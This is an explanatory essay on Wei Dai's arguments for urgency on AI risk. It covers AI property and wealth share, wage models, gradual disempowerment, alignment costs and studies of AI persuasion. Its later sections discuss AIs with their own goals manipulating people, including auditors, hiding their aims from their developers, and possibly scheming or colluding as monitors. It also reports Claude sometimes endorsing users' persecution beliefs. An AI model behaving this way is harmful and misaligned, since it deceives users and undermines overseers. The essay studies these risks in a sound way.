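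Scott Alexander defended the survival of property rights as one possibility among many. Developers currently train AIs to follow a written specification that, among other things, forbids breaking national law. If that training keeps working, superintelligent AIs could advise governments much as a good employee would, and the old economy might grow into the new one because nobody had time to replace it. Other commenters doubted that current models had absorbed their specifications. One noted that new elites often overthrow old ones during technological transitions, as industrial capitalists displaced the aristocracy.

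Alexander also wrote that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". His defence of property assumes that alignment has succeeded, so it doesn't justify delaying alignment work. Assadi's argument is a stronger challenge to Wei Dai because it is meant to apply to misaligned AIs too. Even so, Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also thinks AI rights would strengthen the commercial case for alignment, since a company would need its AIs to want to pay back their training costs. Wei Dai's "likely" is stronger than the historical cases justify. But the protection Assadi describes depends on gradual progress, many competing AIs and rights granted early, and AIs still don't have those rights.

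### Keeping the title and losing the share

Wei Dai's third reason assumes that Assadi is right and property rights will hold. Assadi himself expects AIs to control most property eventually, because they will earn higher wages than people and invest them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett likewise expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and acquire property within existing institutions, which he considers more likely than a violent takeover. His scenario fairly closely matches how Wei Dai's third worry could come true.

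An illustrative calculation shows how the pace depends on growth rates. Let AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and let their wealth grow faster than humans' by a constant gap g, with continuous compounding. After t years,

human share = 99 / (99 + e^(gt)).

With a gap of 10 percentage points a year (g = 0.1), the human share falls to half after about 46 years and to 1% after about 92. With a gap of 100 points, those times shrink to about 4.6 and 9.2 years. If AIs begin with a tenth as much, 0.1% instead of 1%, the human share still falls to half after about 69 years at the 10-point gap.

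The most important assumption is that AIs own what they earn. If people own the AIs, or the companies and data centres behind them, the gains are human wealth, and the human share stays at 100% however much work the AIs do. The likely problem then is inequality among people. The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth rates never closes. Human investors could buy into the fastest-growing businesses and earn the same return as the AIs. If they then spent 3% of their wealth each year while the AIs reinvested everything, the gap would be 3 points, and the human share would take about 153 years to fall to 50%. Taxes and transfers could slow the decline further or stop it.

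Hanson replies that humans can grow richer even as their share of the economy falls. In the 10-point example, if human wealth grows at 3% a year, humans are nearly 16 times richer by the time they own only 1% of the total. He wrote in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that absolute wealth is what matters for many purposes. The exceptions are things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view, for which richer neighbours can outbid you. He thought modest savings and secure property could keep a family's descendants alive even if their wages collapsed, whereas horses, which had no savings, did far worse when cars arrived.

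This is a good answer for anyone concerned about living standards, but a weaker one to Wei Dai, who wrote about human values' share "of the universe". Matter and energy are scarce, like sea views, and once growth runs into physical limits, a larger share for one owner means less for another. Hanson also thinks that every generation gradually loses control to the next, so losing influence to AIs would be nothing new. But human children usually come to care about much of what their parents and neighbours care about, and alignment research is still trying to settle whether AIs will too.

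### What economists predict for wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". He separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. As compute expands, computers take over all the bottlenecks, and output then grows in line with compute. A worker earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of income therefore cannot exceed

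human compute / (total compute + human compute),

where human compute is the amount needed to reproduce everyone's work.

Restrepo uses estimates that the human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, which gives 10^25 to 10^28 for ten billion people. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21, so it would have to grow by a factor of between ten thousand and ten million before the ceiling on labour's share fell to half. At the long-run limit he cites, 10^54, labour's share would be at most about one part in 10^26.

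Total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AGI and producing as they did before. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that the AI economy would use, though Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both. His result partly supports Salib and Goldstein, since people are still paid for their work. But as human work shrinks towards zero as a share of output, so does the relative loss to AIs from ending trade with humans.

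Other models give different results because they make different assumptions about automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that one essential physical task always needs people. In its basic version, where physical work has a fixed weight β in production, labour keeps a share β of income forever. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as the range of human tasks shrinks to nothing, if technology makes the remaining work productive enough. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), expanding AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income from its initial 53%.

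Labour's share of income can fall without the human share falling. In Restrepo's model, the income that workers no longer receive goes to the owners of compute, who may all be human. He suggests paying out this income as a universal income or treating compute as a public resource. Wei Dai's third reason follows only if AIs also come to own the compute or decide how it is used.

### How control could pass without ownership

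Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how the second of these might happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers spend their earnings on what they want, and so direct production towards themselves.

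If AIs do the work, firms and states depend less on people. Firms that keep humans in charge of investment, hiring and purchasing lose to firms that delegate those decisions to faster AI systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content, so it may be slow to protect their economic position, and the companies that profit can lobby against protection. All of this can happen without any AI plotting against people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

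*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AIs might serve them better than they serve themselves. The post also asks whether people could deal with these problems as they appear, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might not be visible until it was too late. This argument is close to Hanson's case for waiting and is persuasive only if governments remain able and willing to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises gradual scenarios for their shared assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

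Automation, control and ownership can change separately, which makes evidence about the present easy to misread. The rise in AI's score on freelance projects and the fall in early-career jobs exposed to AI are evidence about automation, but they don't show who decides what a firm buys or where it invests. Kulveit and colleagues judged in 2025 that individual humans still guided most economic activity, and that people had delegated only a small number of choices, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics. The law that Salib and Goldstein describe in 2026 treats AIs as property, so AIs legally own nothing. That could remain true while people approved more and more decisions they no longer understood, so anyone waiting for AIs to acquire legal wealth might miss the loss of human control altogether.

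### Whether a smaller human share is bad

Wei Dai's third reason is about the share left to human values, which may be quite different from the share that humans own. The commenter who quoted Asimov under *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* was responding to this reason. Wei Dai granted that it might not be an existential disaster if benevolent AIs like Asimov's controlled most of the universe, but he did not expect AIs to turn out that way by default.

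## The cost of aligned AI and the defence against manipulation

The "equally capable, value-aligned AI" that Wei Dai wanted as a defender might not exist in time. If aligned AI is expensive to build and run, companies may deploy unaligned AI first, and the defender may never become as capable as the attacker.

### Design costs, running costs and a late start

A developer pays the design cost of alignment before a system goes into use. This cost includes research into what the system should value, extra training, testing and months of delay. The running cost continues while the system operates. An aligned AI might spend extra computing power checking its plans, stop to consult people, or turn down a profitable action that would hurt somebody. Preventing value drift adds to both costs, because the developer has to check every update and every successor.

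Extra design work for alignment delays a project, while higher running costs slow its growth. Suppose two AI businesses start at the same size and double every six months, but the aligned one starts a year after its rival. It will always be a quarter of the rival's size. If alignment also lowers its growth rate by a tenth, it will be about a seventh of the rival's size five years after the rival began, and about a fourteenth after ten.

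Latecomers sometimes overtake the leader by copying its methods or hiring its staff, and growth doesn't stay exponential forever. Customers might also pay more for an AI they can trust. So Wei Dai's argument is strongest if the running cost is large and permanent, or if the leader can use its head start to shut others out. He thought the work urgent because early research could reduce both costs before the race begins.

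### Control that developers would pay for anyway

A commenter under Wei Dai's list objected that developers already have to make their systems controllable, since "a completely uncontrollable AI is no good to anyone". On this view, only full value alignment adds to the cost, though the commenter thought it was probably much harder than control. Hanson's point that whoever loses control of a system bears the loss supports the objection, because companies would then have a selfish reason to pay for control.

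A company has a commercial reason to fix an AI's failures only when the company bears the losses. It will quickly fix an AI that deletes company records, but it has much less reason to fix one that flatters customers into bad purchases. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy without revealing that it was trying to persuade. It moved opinion by more than 12 points on a 100-point scale. The people talking to it needed an AI that cared about their interests, but its operators already had all the control they needed and had no commercial reason to provide such an AI.

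### What alignment has cost so far

Early results suggested that some alignment training improves a model enough to justify the extra computing power. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original. The trained models did worse on some standard language tests, although mixing in some of the original training data reduced the drop.

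Later results have been more mixed. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. These models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, became safer but worse at reasoning.

An aligned AI can also be less useful to people who profit from behaviour that alignment forbids, such as lying. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief. When they told it to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. Most people would welcome that result, but a propagandist would prefer an AI without the restriction.

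Following instructions, refusing dangerous requests and telling the truth are much narrower than what Wei Dai had in mind. Nobody can yet measure the cost of an AI that keeps human values while it builds its own successors, so his prediction that alignment would be very costly remains a guess. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives the more hopeful impression that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. If that continues, the same work may produce much of both capability and alignment, and the aligned project need not fall behind. The post presents the trend as intuition, and adds that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes.

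### Six weeks' delay at Anthropic

Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). No incident had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the models' abilities to alignment projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

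The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect on AI progress and got a much smaller number. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research and development continue during the pause.

Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Lifland estimates that waiting this long throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence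 by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The model's estimate of two to three days concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not which developer is ahead. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead if it stopped all work for six weeks. Anthropic probably lost less, because it kept most of its research going. The episode is decent evidence that a leading developer can do some extra alignment work and stay ahead. It provides little evidence about whether a latecomer could catch up, because Anthropic already had strong models and customers when it paused, and it was not trying to solve value alignment in full.

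Lifland's own view is closer to Wei Dai's. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and believes companies can build AI safely. If Lifland is right about how long the slowdown must last, careful developers who slow down alone will lose to careless ones, as Wei Dai feared.

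### How persuasive AI has become

AI systems can now change people's minds better than expert humans, at least in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

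| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

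In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

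*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, reached a similar conclusion. Its 76,977 participants talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that additional training for persuasion and prompting models to include many facts increased persuasiveness more than making the models bigger, while tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect.

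Much of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after the newer experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion is also much weaker when an AI has to wait for a subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single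 open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world.

Harm can also occur without anyone planning a campaign. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that risked giving users a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that were not really their own, or plans at odds with their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk, but the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Claude sometimes endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, or gave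 firm moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training an AI to please them could make the problem worse. The study assessed risk from transcripts and did not establish how often users' beliefs or values actually changed.

### From obedient chatbots to superintelligence

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, today's models argued for positions that researchers had chosen. Wei Dai was worried about superintelligent AIs acting for their own benefit, which these experiments cannot test. The experiments also mostly concern political opinions, whereas he was thinking of whole sets of beliefs and values.

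The current method may not scale up to the manipulation he feared. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or 2.6 per doubling. At that rate, another 10 points would require more than 500 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or almost 40 a minute, which is more than anyone could read. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that an AI would need a different technique to gain much more influence over a person in one conversation.

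Wei Dai's examples, cults and philosophical arguments, work differently from covert chatbots. Cults rely on friendship, isolation and time, while a very good philosophical argument might need only one claim. A covert chatbot has to wait for a particular topic to come up, but an AI that somebody consults every day could steer the conversation or influence many decisions a little at a time. It could also focus on the few people whose decisions matter most to it, such as its auditors. The weak result for covert persuasion is reassuring about chatbots and elections today, but much less reassuring about an AI with its own goals and years to pursue them.

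### Ways to protect a mind

A commenter suggested to Wei Dai that training concentration and present-moment awareness would probably help against manipulation. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments which suggest that arguing back helps, though they did not test meditation. People discussed a matter of opinion with an AI, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, apparently because they thought its position was fixed, and it persuaded them more.

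Reminding people to be suspicious of AI protects them fairly well against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that developers can prompt AI to persuade people and that it may present facts selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut how much the AI changed participants' views by about 48%, without significantly lowering their general trust in AI.

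Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a warning's effect depends on what it discloses. They gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot. It moved opinion by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone already knew it was an AI, so the label added no new information. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

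That still leaves half the effect, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day. Disclosure also depends on somebody knowing the AI's aim and reporting it honestly. An AI pursuing its own goals would have strong reason to hide them, even from the company that made it. Slowing AI down to human speed removes its lead over expert debaters but still leaves it as persuasive as they are. Few companies would voluntarily accept the ongoing loss of speed.

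AI assistants that check claims are the closest thing to Wei Dai's defender. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. An assistant could check dozens of claims in the time a person takes to read the first few. It might not need to be as capable as the attacker, since checking a fact is often easier than inventing a convincing falsehood. If so, the defender could be cheaper than Wei Dai assumed.

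The assistant still has to be trustworthy. Windows on Theory argues that people can currently use models to monitor other models because there is little sign of scheming or collusion among them, but warns that this could change. Even an honest assistant would have trouble checking an argument that is accurate but leaves out the important facts. Moral arguments would be harder still to check, because there may be no fact to look up.
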